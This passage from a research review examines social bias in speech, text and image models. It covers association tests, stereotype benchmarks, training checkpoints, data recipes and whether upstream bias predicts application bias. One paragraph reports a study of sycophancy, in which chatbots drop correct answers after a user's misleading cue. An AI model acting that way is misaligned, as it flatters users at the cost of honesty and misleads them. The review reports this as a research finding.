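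The upstream and downstream measurements were also closely related. SpEAT scores a recording by how much closer it lies to the actors' positive recordings than to their negative ones, which is a crude way to rate emotion. The add-on learned to rate emotion from 1,800 recordings by the same actors, including the 120 that SpEAT used. This design made some agreement likely, so 69% seems modest.

The 96 results are not independent. All 16 models processed the same recordings, so a peculiarity of the older speakers' recordings, for example, could push every model in the same direction. Models in the same family also share a design and often training data. If the results were independent coin tosses, 48 would agree on average, and 66 or more would agree less than once in 4,000 attempts. The most cautious approach is to average over the models and count only the six comparisons. The upstream and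 downstream averages agreed in direction in five of them, and six coin tosses would produce five or more agreements about 11% of the time.

Using 48 as the baseline is also a problem because 79 of the 96 upstream scores favoured the group that people tend to favour. If four-fifths of the emotion ratings also favoured that group, pairing upstream and downstream results at random would yield about 67 agreements. The evidence supports the claim that speech models and the emotion classifiers built on them tend to favour the same groups. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a speech model with a worse SpEAT score produces a worse emotion classifier.

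### Sentence pairs

Researchers can also test language models by comparing the probabilities they assign to words, without measuring angles between representations. StereoSet, a benchmark from 2020, includes sentences with a gap, such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", and three words that could fill it. "Soft" fits the stereotype, "determined" goes against it and "fish" makes no sense. The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotyped word to the anti-stereotyped one, and 50% counts as unbiased. A model that chose at random would also score 50%, so the nonsense words help distinguish it from an unbiased model that understands the sentences.

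CrowS-Pairs, which researchers at New York University released the same year, uses pairs of whole sentences. An item in this style would compare "Women are bad at maths" with "Men are bad at maths" and measure in which version the model assigns the shared words a higher probability. According to VentureBeat, CrowS-Pairs covers nine types of bias and concentrates on historically disadvantaged groups in the United States. The same article reports that researchers from MIT, Intel and the Canadian initiative CIFAR found high levels of bias in BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2, which date from 2018 and 2019.

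Many of the items have faults. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues) examined four benchmarks built from contrasting sentences and found problems that threaten their validity as measures of stereotyping. A common fault is that the two sentences differ in more than one way. If an item compared "My Ethiopian neighbour is poor" with "My Swiss neighbour is rich", it would be unclear whether the model was responding to the nationality, the wealth or the combination. Some items express no recognisable stereotype. Others may contrast groups that are not natural counterparts, or contain a grammatical error in one sentence that makes the other more probable.

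The scoring loses information even when the items are sound. A model that assigns the stereotyped sentence a slightly higher likelihood gets the same mark as one that assigns it a much higher likelihood. A model with strong stereotypes about half the groups and equally strong reversed stereotypes about the rest could get the ideal score of 50%.

### What an association score can establish

An association test can show that a model learned an association in pre-training if the raw input does not already produce the same score. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) checked this for speech in *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*. They ran SpEAT on ten models and on four acoustic measures calculated directly from the sound without any learning.

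| Group favoured | Ten speech models | Four acoustic measures |
|---|---|---|
| US over Korean accents | 0.21 to 0.69 | −0.12 to 0.13 |
| Young over old | 0.14 to 0.52 | −0.32 to 0.39 |
| Women over men | 0.07 to 1.33 | −0.04 to 0.50 |

The preference for US accents is almost absent from the acoustic measures, so the models probably acquired it in training. The gender result is harder to interpret because one acoustic measure, a standard summary of a sound's frequencies, already gives a medium effect of 0.50. Women's voices may share some acoustic features with the actors' happy or calm recordings, in which case part of the models' score would not reflect a learned stereotype.

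Scores also vary with choices that have little to do with society. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of wav2vec 2.0 of nearly equal size on the same audiobooks, one with three layers and one with twelve. The gender score was 0.07 for the shallow version and 0.85 for the deep one. Slaughter and colleagues tried 30 ways of combining a model's time slices and layers, and the share of results in the human direction ranged from 47% to 92%. (Later experiments have probed speech models layer by layer.)

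More recordings make the results much more precise. Slaughter and colleagues estimated that the standard error of d averages 0.75 with two recordings per group, 0.33 with ten and 0.12 with 60. With ten, a true effect of 0.5 could easily be measured as zero or 1.0. They also repeated the accent comparison with eight short clips per accent from an earlier study of human listeners, all from one American and one Korean speaker. The average result changed direction. Three other comparisons repeated with different recordings gave averages similar to the originals.

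Even a precise d does not measure how large an association is. If every s in the table of names were a hundred times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and d would still be 1.35. A high score can therefore come from differences too small to influence any application. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with WEAT for another reason, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

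An association score cannot show whether a downstream application uses the association. A classifier that identifies surgeons from their biographies may rely on words such as "scalpel" rather than the person's name, even if the frozen model it is built on associates that name with the home. Researchers therefore have to measure bias in the application itself.

### Tests of newer models

The early findings describe models that developers have long since replaced. Researchers later tested other image models that learn without labels, and then compared 131 versions of CLIP. Sirotkin (2022) points out in *A Study on the Distribution of Social Biases* that learning without labels may avoid biased labels, but the images can still contain social biases, and these models need so much data that developers often cannot check it.

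Outsiders can seldom inspect a commercial language model's representations, so researchers have returned to tests closer to the human IAT, which observe only behaviour. Abramski and colleagues describe one of these, the LLM Word Association Test, which Bai and colleagues published in 2025. In this test, a chatbot assigns words such as "home", "career", "art" and "science" to either "Julia" or "Ben". Chatbots that show little bias when asked directly can still show it in this kind of test. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly with human IAT results because the two methods measure bias so differently.

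Abramski and colleagues tried to compare people and models directly by using the same task for both. People had responded to about 12,000 cue words with the first three words that came to mind, 100 times for each cue, and a matching dataset contained responses from Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku. They built a network from each dataset, linking two words more strongly the more often one prompted the other. They then activated a word such as "woman", let the activation spread along the links and compared how much reached each stereotyped adjective with how much reached it from "man".

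The models' biases matched people's in some respects and differed in others, whereas GloVe had shown every human bias that Caliskan and colleagues tested.

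## How training data and training stages shape the bias

Association tests on a finished model show that it learned an association, but not when or from what data. To find that out, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training, and ideally the training data too. Few companies publish either, but two families of text models, Pythia and OLMo, are exceptions.

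OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion weights, was trained in three phases. Pre-training used about four trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, and mid-training used about 51 billion more from a different mix. Post-training then turned the model into a chatbot, using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

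### When stereotypes appear in text models

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, scored more than 780 checkpoints on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, after adjusting each sentence's probability for its length. These are the percentages of CrowS-Pairs items on which OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence:

| Point in training | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion |
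|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% |
| 10,000 steps (0.5% of pre-training) | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 34.2% |
| 130,000 steps (6.8%) | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% |
| End of pre-training | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.4% | 43.2% |
| End of mid-training | 59.7% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| Finished chatbot | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% |

The overall score rose by 13.6 points during pre-training, and 12 of those points came in the first 7% of the steps. It barely changed in the later phases, though the race score fell by about three points.

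The rise may depend more on how much text a model has processed than on the share of training it has completed. The first 7% of OLMo 2 1B's pre-training covered about 270 billion tokens, nearly as many as Pythia 1B processed in its entire training. In Pythia 1B, only about 60% of the rise had occurred after 6% of the steps.

The first row of the table also gives a reason to question the usual reading of 50% as unbiased. The untrained model chose the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the religion pairs, although it had not been trained on any text about religion. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so after the length adjustment it favours whichever sentence has fewer tokens for its length. The finished chatbot's 44% on religion is 23 points above the untrained model's score, even though the usual reading would treat it as a slight preference against stereotypes.

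### Word co-occurrence

Yahia and colleagues suspected that models pick up stereotypes in the same way as they pick up language in general, by learning which words tend to appear together. To test this, they measured how strongly the words in each benchmark item were associated in samples of the models' own training text. Their measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would if they were unrelated:

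PMI(u, v) = log₂ [count of u near v × total words / (count of u × count of v)]

"Near" means within 40 words, and the researchers added 1 to each count to avoid zeros.

One of their items contrasts "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with the same sentence about diligent people. Suppose a sample of 100 million words contains "Italy" 10,000 times, "lazy" 2,000 times and "diligent" 1,000 times. "Lazy" appears near "Italy" 32 times and "diligent" 8 times. Ignoring the added 1s, the PMI is log₂ 160, or 7.3, for "lazy" and log₂ 80, or 6.3, for "diligent". The difference is 1, so the link with "lazy" is twice as strong. The raw counts differ by a factor of four, but "lazy" is also twice as common in the sample overall.

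The researchers then checked whether items with a larger difference in the text also drew a stronger stereotyped preference from the model. Word frequency and sentence length could produce such a relation by themselves, so the researchers ranked the items on every variable, used regression to remove the part of each ranking that these two factors could predict, and correlated what was left.

Co-occurrence counts did not correlate with the models' preferences before training. The correlation became consistently positive from step 2,000 in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, and it was positive for most types of bias. It rose while the models were learning to predict text and changed little in later phases. This supports co-occurrence as a source of the bias, but the researchers did not remove any co-occurrences to see whether the bias disappeared. Something else in the text, such as explicit statements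 of a stereotype, could raise both the counts and the models' preferences.

### Differences that the averages hide

The final bias score also depends on chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training text.

| CrowS-Pairs category | Pairs | Lowest seed | Highest seed | Range in points |
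|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 72 | 45.8% | 65.3% | 19.4 |
| Disability | 65 | 64.6% | 76.9% | 12.3 |
| Age | 91 | 37.4% | 48.4% | 11.0 |
| Race | 508 | 45.3% | 52.0% | 6.7 |
| Gender | 320 | 56.9% | 61.3% | 4.4 |
| All pairs | 1,677 | 48.8% | 52.8% | 3.9 |

A developer who trained only one copy could have reported either a clear bias about physical appearance or a slight bias in the opposite direction. But the range of 19.44 points is only 14 of 72 pairs, and ten sets of 72 random answers with the same average would typically spread over about 18 points. The result is a good reason to distrust scores for small categories, but weaker evidence that bias about appearance is unusually sensitive to the seed.

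The copy closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and the ranking of the copies changed during training, so choosing a favourable seed would not solve the problem.

The choice of training text made a somewhat larger difference. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% across 25 models with a billion weights each, trained on different data recipes. Some of that spread is probably due to chance too, because only one seed was used per recipe.

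Few changes to the data had a consistent effect. Removing text from Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. The lowest CrowS-Pairs score came from a much stricter filter, which kept 3% of a collection and reduced the score from 59.2% to 52.0%. The same filter changed the StereoSet score by only two points.

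### What post-training leaves in place

A stable score could conceal a change in how the model produces it. Yahia and colleagues looked for such a change with activation patching, a technique that replaces some of the numbers a model computes while it processes a sentence. These numbers are called activations. The test has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads both sentences of a pair normally. The researchers record every activation and measure how much more probable the stereotyped sentence is. For gender in OLMo 2 1B before post-training, the average difference in log-probability per token was 0.241.
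2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the representation of the word for the group, such as "girl". The preference fell to 0.145.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore one clean activation. Restoring the group word's activation at the first layer brought the preference back up to about 0.212.

The final figure is the share of the lost preference that the restored activation recovers:

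(restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.212 − 0.145) / (0.241 − 0.145) = 0.70

A value near 1 means the activation carries nearly all the information that the noise destroyed, and a value near 0 means it carries almost none.

The researchers repeated the test on the chatbot versions of OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found that the same positions and layers mattered. They then swapped activations between versions, for instance by placing one from the original Qwen model into the chatbot. At the first layer, the share recovered with a swapped activation was within 0.024 of the share recovered with the model's own. Post-training therefore left the relevant representations nearly interchangeable between versions.

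That may be partly because post-training hardly changed these models' weights. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after post-training was typically 0.995 for OLMo and above 0.999 for Qwen. Heavier fine-tuning could have a larger effect.

The test also leaves much of the measured preference unexplained, because adding noise to the group word removed only 40% of OLMo's preference in the gender pairs. The remaining 60% may come from traces of the word that survived the noise, or it may have nothing to do with gender, for example if the stereotyped adjectives fit the rest of the sentence better.

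### Whether debiasing belongs in pre-training

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. Their results show that ordinary post-training, which aims mainly to make a model useful, does not remedy stereotyped sentence preferences. In two of the three model families, it even strengthened stereotypes about professions, by 14% in OLMo and 10% in Qwen. But the study did not test post-training designed to remove stereotypes, and it found no dependable way to remove them during pre-training among its 25 data recipes.

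A more basic limitation is that sentence preferences are an upstream measure. The researchers also tried BBQ, a benchmark in which models answer multiple-choice questions about people, but the smaller OLMo models tended to choose particular answer letters regardless of the question. Because stereotyped answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model that always answers "A" gets a bias score near zero. BBQ, the test closest to an application, was therefore unreliable for much of training.

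The effect of post-training looks different in written stories. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B write about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state gender. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times the pre-trained model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the pre-trained model's characters had been women, the final increase would bring the share to 76%.

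Post-training made women more common across occupations, but the stereotyped differences between occupations persisted. A correlation across jobs would show little of the overall increase in women, although anyone who used the model to write sample biographies would notice it.

Simple counts do not explain the shift. The example answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared in them more often with men. Part of the first jump may come from the different prompts, because the pre-trained model had to continue a first-person description while the later versions received an instruction. This difference cannot explain the further increases between the later versions.

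### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Comparing successive checkpoints cannot fully separate the influence of pre-training from that of fine-tuning, because each model has only one training history. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the two influences by fine-tuning each of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for each of the four combinations.

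The 32 tests covered cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, rather than social biases, although they included stereotyping and in-group bias. In a test of anchoring, for example, a model chooses what percentage of a budget to allocate. One version of the prompt begins with a question about whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score measures how far that irrelevant number shifts the answer.

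The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and used the silhouette score to measure how well different groupings separated the models. The silhouette score is 1 when groups are compact and far apart and about 0 when they overlap. Grouping the models by pre-trained model gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. The pattern was the same for publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

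Pre-training therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but a silhouette of 0.104 means the groups still overlap heavily. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so "pre-training" here covers every difference between the two models before fine-tuning. The main experiment used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, which may have limited how much the new data could change the models.

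Some of the biases hardly showed until fine-tuning. On a test of whether believable conclusions distort logical judgement, the original OLMo scored 0.04 and the original T5 scored −0.03, both so close to zero that an audit would have missed the bias. After fine-tuning on their usual data, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as fine-tuning bringing out tendencies the models had already acquired in pre-training.

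Other biases seem to originate mostly in post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models abandoned a correct answer after a misleading cue, such as a user saying "I think the answer is C". In four of five model families, the pre-trained version did so at most 4% as often as the chatbot. The exception was Qwen2.5, whose developers had used earlier chatbots to filter its pre-training data and write some of it.

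Deference to a user's opinion is not a social bias, but it suggests that the right stage for a correction depends on the behaviour. Web text is full of stereotypes for a model to learn in pre-training, while training on preferred answers could easily encourage deference.

### Image models and their captions

CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions, so what it associates with a group depends on which words accompany pictures of that group. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce representations of the same length. CLIP trains on a large batch of pairs at a time, and a batch of 1,000 pairs has 1,000 correct combinations of image and caption and 999,000 incorrect ones. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the correct combinations and lower that of the others. If captions mention kitchens more often when the picture shows a woman,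 placing pictures of women closer to the word "kitchen" helps CLIP find the right caption.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how closely gender bias in models follows the training data, using a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They used software to find some 200 million people and label their apparent gender, then counted how often men and women appeared with particular categories in the captions. A straight-line fit to these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Like the PMI result for text, this is a correlation, but it covers nearly the whole training collection instead of a sample. The rest of the bias could come from indirect associations, labelling errors or the training process.

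*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets to find out which features of training most affect bias. Each model was given 26 association tests, using images, text or both, that measured how closely it linked groups or objects with pleasantness. A regression estimated the separate effects of the choice of dataset, the architecture, the number of weights and the amount of data, and only the choice of dataset had a significant effect.

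Models trained on CC12M, a dataset of 12 million image-caption pairs, had the lowest bias scores. Its captions replace people's names with a generic marker, which may have removed some information about social groups. Models trained on datasets that a neural network had filtered to improve performance had the highest scores (a coefficient of 0.61 relative to CC12M), followed by those trained on datasets filtered by simpler rules (about 0.36 to 0.40).

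Filtering training data could pass bias from one model to the next. LAION's creators kept only the image-caption pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as similar enough. If that model placed "doctor" closer to pictures of men, the filter would have removed correctly captioned pictures of female doctors more often than those of male doctors. Ghate and colleagues did not test this mechanism.

Their measure of bias also includes harmless associations. About a third of the tests compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, and the regression pools these with the tests on race, gender and age. A dataset could therefore appear to increase bias partly because models trained on it associate flowers with pleasantness.

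The same problem affects the study's best-known result, that upstream bias correlates at 0.3 to 0.8 with general accuracy on 35 tasks, such as recognising objects or detecting eye disease in scans.

| Association with pleasantness | Significant correlations with performance |
|---|---|
| Flowers over insects | 0.44 to 0.69 in all four combinations of images and text |
| Instruments over weapons | 0.71 to 0.82 in all four |
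| White people over Black people | 0.35, with images only |
| Women over men | −0.51 (images of people, words for pleasantness) and −0.27 (text only) |

Eight of the nine positive correlations concern objects. The ninth, from a test of race, is the only evidence that better models hold stronger social biases. For gender, more accurate models linked women with pleasantness less strongly relative to men, and for age the correlations were mostly not significant. Ghate and colleagues did not measure whether the more biased models treated groups differently in any of the 35 tasks, so the correlations are not evidence for or against bias transfer.

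Researchers disagree about the effect of dataset size. Ghate and colleagues found no effect, while an earlier comparison of nine CLIP models had linked larger datasets with less bias. According to Girrbach and colleagues, two other studies found more bias in models trained on a two-billion-pair version of LAION than in those trained on the 400-million-pair version. If content matters more than quantity, as Ghate and colleagues argue, all of these results could be correct for the datasets involved.

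### Speech recordings

There is little comparable work on speech. The closest is *Don't speak too fast* (2021), which concerns performance gaps instead of associations. It pre-trained two types of speech model, TERA and APC, on recordings with different proportions of male and female voices, then tested them on several downstream tasks. Unlike the text and image comparisons, this experiment deliberately changed one property of the pre-training data.

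Pre-training on gender-balanced speech generally gave the best results, but an imbalance did not always do much harm. Adding a small amount of speech from the under-represented gender could make a model match or even slightly outperform one trained on balanced data. The effect on each gender depended on the task. In speaker identification, accuracy for women dropped rapidly as the share of male voices rose, and the reverse happened for men. Emotion recognition was largely unaffected.

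Researchers have traced the associations of text and image models back to their training data, but no study seems to have done this for a speech model. The training recordings cannot be the only influence on a speech model's associations, because the shallow and deep models that Lin and colleagues trained on the same audiobooks had very different gender scores. To measure the recordings' contribution, researchers would need to know how cheerful the men and women in the audiobooks sound, which they could not learn by counting words in a transcript.

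## Whether more biased models produce more biased applications

Tracing a model's bias to its training data does not show whether the bias affects applications built on the model. One way to test this is to score several models for bias, build the same application on each, and see whether the more biased models produce more biased applications. Researchers who trained their applications on task data have mostly found weak or inconsistent correlations, while those who used models without further training have found strong ones. But the two groups also compared different things, so training may not explain the difference in their results.

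### Applications trained on word embeddings

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) studied word embeddings, which are small enough to train in many versions. They trained embeddings with two methods, word2vec and fastText, and made versions with more or less bias than the original. To reduce gender bias, they either removed some stereotyped sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", from the training text, or moved the representations of words like "she" and "housekeeper" further apart after training. To increase it, they removed anti-stereotyped sentences or moved the stereotyped pairs closer together.

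They scored every version with WEAT, froze it and trained an application on top. The application was either a coreference system, which works out whom a pronoun refers to, or a hate speech detector for English or Spanish tweets. They tested the coreference system on WinoBias, a benchmark of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and measured how much better it did when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the job.

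The clearest link was a moderate positive correlation in coreference with word2vec. Coreference with fastText showed no correlation. English hate speech detection showed no overall correlation because the two ways of altering the bias had opposite effects. Moving the finished representations produced a moderate positive correlation with the gap in recall (the true-positive rate), and removing sentences produced a moderate negative one. The Spanish detectors showed no positive correlation for bias about women. They showed one for bias about migrants under a single set of conditions, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues attributed it to noise.

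The choice of embedding method could reverse a performance gap. Before any alteration, the English detector built on fastText had a precision (the share of flagged tweets that were hateful) 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women. With word2vec, on the same tweets and with the same classifier design, precision was 4 points lower for tweets aimed at men.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) suspected that the upstream and downstream tests had measured different biases. One of the WEAT lists compares maths with the arts, for instance, while WinoBias concerns jobs. They repeated the English experiment using 45 embeddings with different levels of bias, and added WEAT scores based on words from each application's test data.

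| Downstream gap | Correlation using standard WEAT words | Correlation using matched words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, stereotyped and anti-stereotyped jobs | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech aimed at men and at women | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech detection in white-sounding and African-American-sounding tweets | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the words greatly changed the coreference result but had little effect on the hate speech result. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a coreference system has to link an occupation to a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT compares, whereas a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

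Katô and Miyao used the matched words to alter the embeddings as well as to measure bias, so in the matched condition they altered the embeddings of the same occupations that appear in WinoBias. In the other condition they altered words about careers, family, maths, science and the arts, and there is little reason to expect this to change how a system treats a physician or a secretary. Part of the contrast in the table may therefore come from which words they altered rather than how they measured bias.

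The coreference result is still good evidence of transfer. Katô and Miyao set the upstream bias themselves and kept the task data fixed, so the correlation is unlikely to come from a shared source. But a WEAT score of zero did not guarantee an unbiased application, because an embedding with that score still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

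### Fine-tuned language models

Full language models are too expensive to train in dozens of versions, so researchers have mostly compared existing ones. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. It used two upstream tests, CEAT and ILPS, to measure how closely each model linked groups with pleasant and unpleasant words. CEAT adapts WEAT to models that represent words in context, and ILPS measures how much naming a group raises the probability of a word such as "happy".

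For the downstream tasks, they fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and hate speech. They also had 12 of the models, without fine-tuning, continue text from Wikipedia, and used classifiers to score the continuations for toxicity and sentiment.

The 24 correlations for gender, race and religion ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative. They averaged 0.01 both for the fine-tuned classifiers and for the text that models wrote without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot be the only reason the correlations were weak.

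As with word embeddings, correlations rose when the tests matched more closely. When Cao and colleagues replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, its nine correlations with the toxicity measures rose from an average of 0.11 to 0.39. The largest rise, from 0.21 to 0.91, was for gender in text the models wrote. Matching helped less with stereotypes. The correlation between StereoSet and stereotypes about race in the models' writing rose from −0.18 to 0.08 when both tests covered the same racial groups, and to 0.02 when both used sentences from the same source.

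Their method may also have missed some links between upstream and downstream bias or shown false ones, because they summarized each test's results as the variance of a model's scores across groups. A model that was most biased against Asian people upstream and against white people downstream could have high variance in both tests and so appear consistent.

Noise in the tests is another reason to expect low figures. If R is the reliability of a test, meaning the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models, a standard approximation is

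observed correlation = true correlation × √(R upstream × R downstream).

If the true correlation were 0.8 and both measures had a reliability of 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of 0.4 on average. In a study of 19 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so researchers would often report no link. Cao and colleagues found that downstream scores depended on incidental settings. When they raised GPT-2's temperature, which controls how random its writing is, from 0.5 to 1.0, the share of sentences with negative sentiment rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

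Upstream tests can be unreliable too. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) placed gendered words and professions in bland sentences and ran an association test on 20 random sets of professions. Bias scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" had a slight negative correlation, even though the two sentences contain the same words. Tests that disagree this much cannot all predict the bias of the same application.

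Delobelle and colleagues fine-tuned five language models to identify occupations from biographies. In their 2021 preprint, they reported that the resulting gender gap correlated strongly with some upstream measures, including one variant of WEAT, and less strongly with CrowS-Pairs. In the version published in 2022, they concluded that there was "no tangible evidence" of a relation between upstream and downstream bias. Five models could hardly settle the question, because a correlation across five must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant.

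Association tests may work better on a model after it has been fine-tuned. Hosseinpour's 2026 master's thesis, *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models*, compared seven models before and after training them to detect toxic comments. After fine-tuning, one CEAT test ranked the models similarly to a ranking by the gap in false-positive rates between harmless comments that mention men and those that mention women. By that stage, though, the developer has a working classifier and can measure the false-positive gap directly.

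### CLIP models joined to a language model

Fine-tuned models that combine images and text have given similar results. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 study of such models by Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues, which is separate from Cabello and colleagues' comparison of thirteen text models. The 2023 study found that upstream and downstream bias did not correlate consistently, but that gender-neutral pre-training reduced disparities between groups. Changing pre-training can therefore reduce disparities even where upstream scores are poor predictors.

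Ramos and colleagues kept almost everything except the pre-trained model constant. They chose ten CLIP models from a set of 29. The ten had similar general accuracy (60% to 65%) but different levels of bias. They joined each one to the same language model, Phi-3, and froze both. Using the same data and settings each time, they trained only a small connector that converts CLIP's representations into input for Phi-3. The finished systems wrote captions for pictures and answered questions about them.

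Upstream, the researchers measured whether CLIP found the right caption equally often for each group, and whether neutral descriptions of a person matched some groups' faces more than others'. Downstream, they measured gaps in the quality of captions and answers, and how much the output depended on the gender or skin tone of the people pictured.

None of the 28 correlations between these measures was significant, and most were weak. The strongest (0.61, p = 0.06) was between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the finished systems. The direction of a gap did not reliably carry over either. A CLIP model that did better on pictures of lighter-skinned people did not always yield a system that answered questions about them more accurately.

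A study of ten models can reliably detect only a very strong link. A rank correlation among ten models has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so if the true value were 0.5, a study of this size would miss it about 70% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 0.61 runs from roughly zero to 0.9.

The 28 results are more informative together than individually. If every true correlation were 0.5, about eight of the results should have been significant. But all 28 depend on the same ten models, so an unlucky choice of models could have hidden a link in many of them at once.

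Ramos and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to convergence. The connector has to produce representations that suit Phi-3, so the ten systems may end up with nearly the same representations whichever CLIP model they contain. To check this, they calculated the similarity of every pair of images within each model, then compared these values across models. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after, and the standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003.

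These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the comparison uses cosines, which tend to be high between any two lists of positive numbers. Suppose three pairs of images have similarities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 in one model and 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 in another. The cosine between the lists is 0.995, although the order of the pairs is reversed. Some of the rise to 0.994 could come from all images becoming more alike within each system. The measure also reflects the similarities among all the images and does not isolate gender or skin tone.

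Pre-training would still matter even with full convergence, because Phi-3 is itself a pre-trained model and its biases were the same in all ten systems. A bias that every system gets from Phi-3 cannot show up in a correlation across CLIP models.

The choice of test images may also have weakened the link. When Ramos and colleagues measured gender bias in all 29 CLIP models on subsets of a picture collection, the model with the fourth-lowest bias on the full collection had the highest bias on pictures containing guitars. Scores on the full collection correlated at 0.59 with scores on watermarked pictures, but only at −0.12 to 0.29 with scores on four other subsets. Noise from the small subsets explains some of these differences. Even so, a ranking of models on one set of pictures may not hold for the pictures an application's users upload.

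### Prompted language models

Sivakumar and colleagues extended a 2024 study led by Mackraz, testing four language models on WinoBias. They measured bias the same way upstream and downstream, as the effect of a pronoun's gender on the model's choice of occupation. Upstream, they took the choice from the probabilities the model gave to the two occupations as the next words. Downstream, they asked the model a multiple-choice question.

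The correlation across WinoBias's 40 occupations was also at least 0.94 when the prompt included three worked examples. It stayed at 0.90 or above when Llama 3 8B received between 20 and 100 examples, including sets in which every answer went against the stereotype. Asking that model to reason step by step before answering gave a correlation of 0.97.

The pattern was hard to remove with other prompts as well. In Llama 3 8B, most of the debiasing instructions left the correlation at about 0.96. One method, which first replaces gendered terms with neutral placeholders, reduced the correlation to 0.69 and cut the average bias from 27.79% to 5.67%. Telling the model that everyone in a stereotypically female job is a man, and that everyone in a stereotypically male job is a woman, turned the correlation negative, to −0.62. The same instruction gave a correlation of −0.80 in Llama 3 70B but left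 it at 0.87 in Falcon 40B.

A high correlation is easier to reach with these occupations because WinoBias uses jobs that lean clearly towards men or women. Suppose half of 40 jobs average +30 points and half −30 in both tests, with a standard deviation of 12 within each half and no relation between the tests beyond that split. The correlation would still be 900 / (900 + 144), or 0.86. Researchers could check how much of the result is specific to each model by correlating one model's upstream scores with a different model's answers. If that correlation also exceeded 0.9, the result would mostly show that language models reproduce society's stereotypes about jobs.

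For other attributes, Sivakumar and colleagues used questions from BBQ and found lower limits of 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.98 for age, 0.79 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. They listed only the attributes with significant results, which makes the overall results look stronger. The figure for age comes from two classes, old and not old, with five random seeds each, and ten points in two tight clusters almost always give a correlation close to 1 or −1.

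As Llama 3 70B showed, prompting can reduce the average size of a bias without disturbing its pattern across jobs. The reduction was not the same in every model, as the averages with three worked examples in the prompt show:

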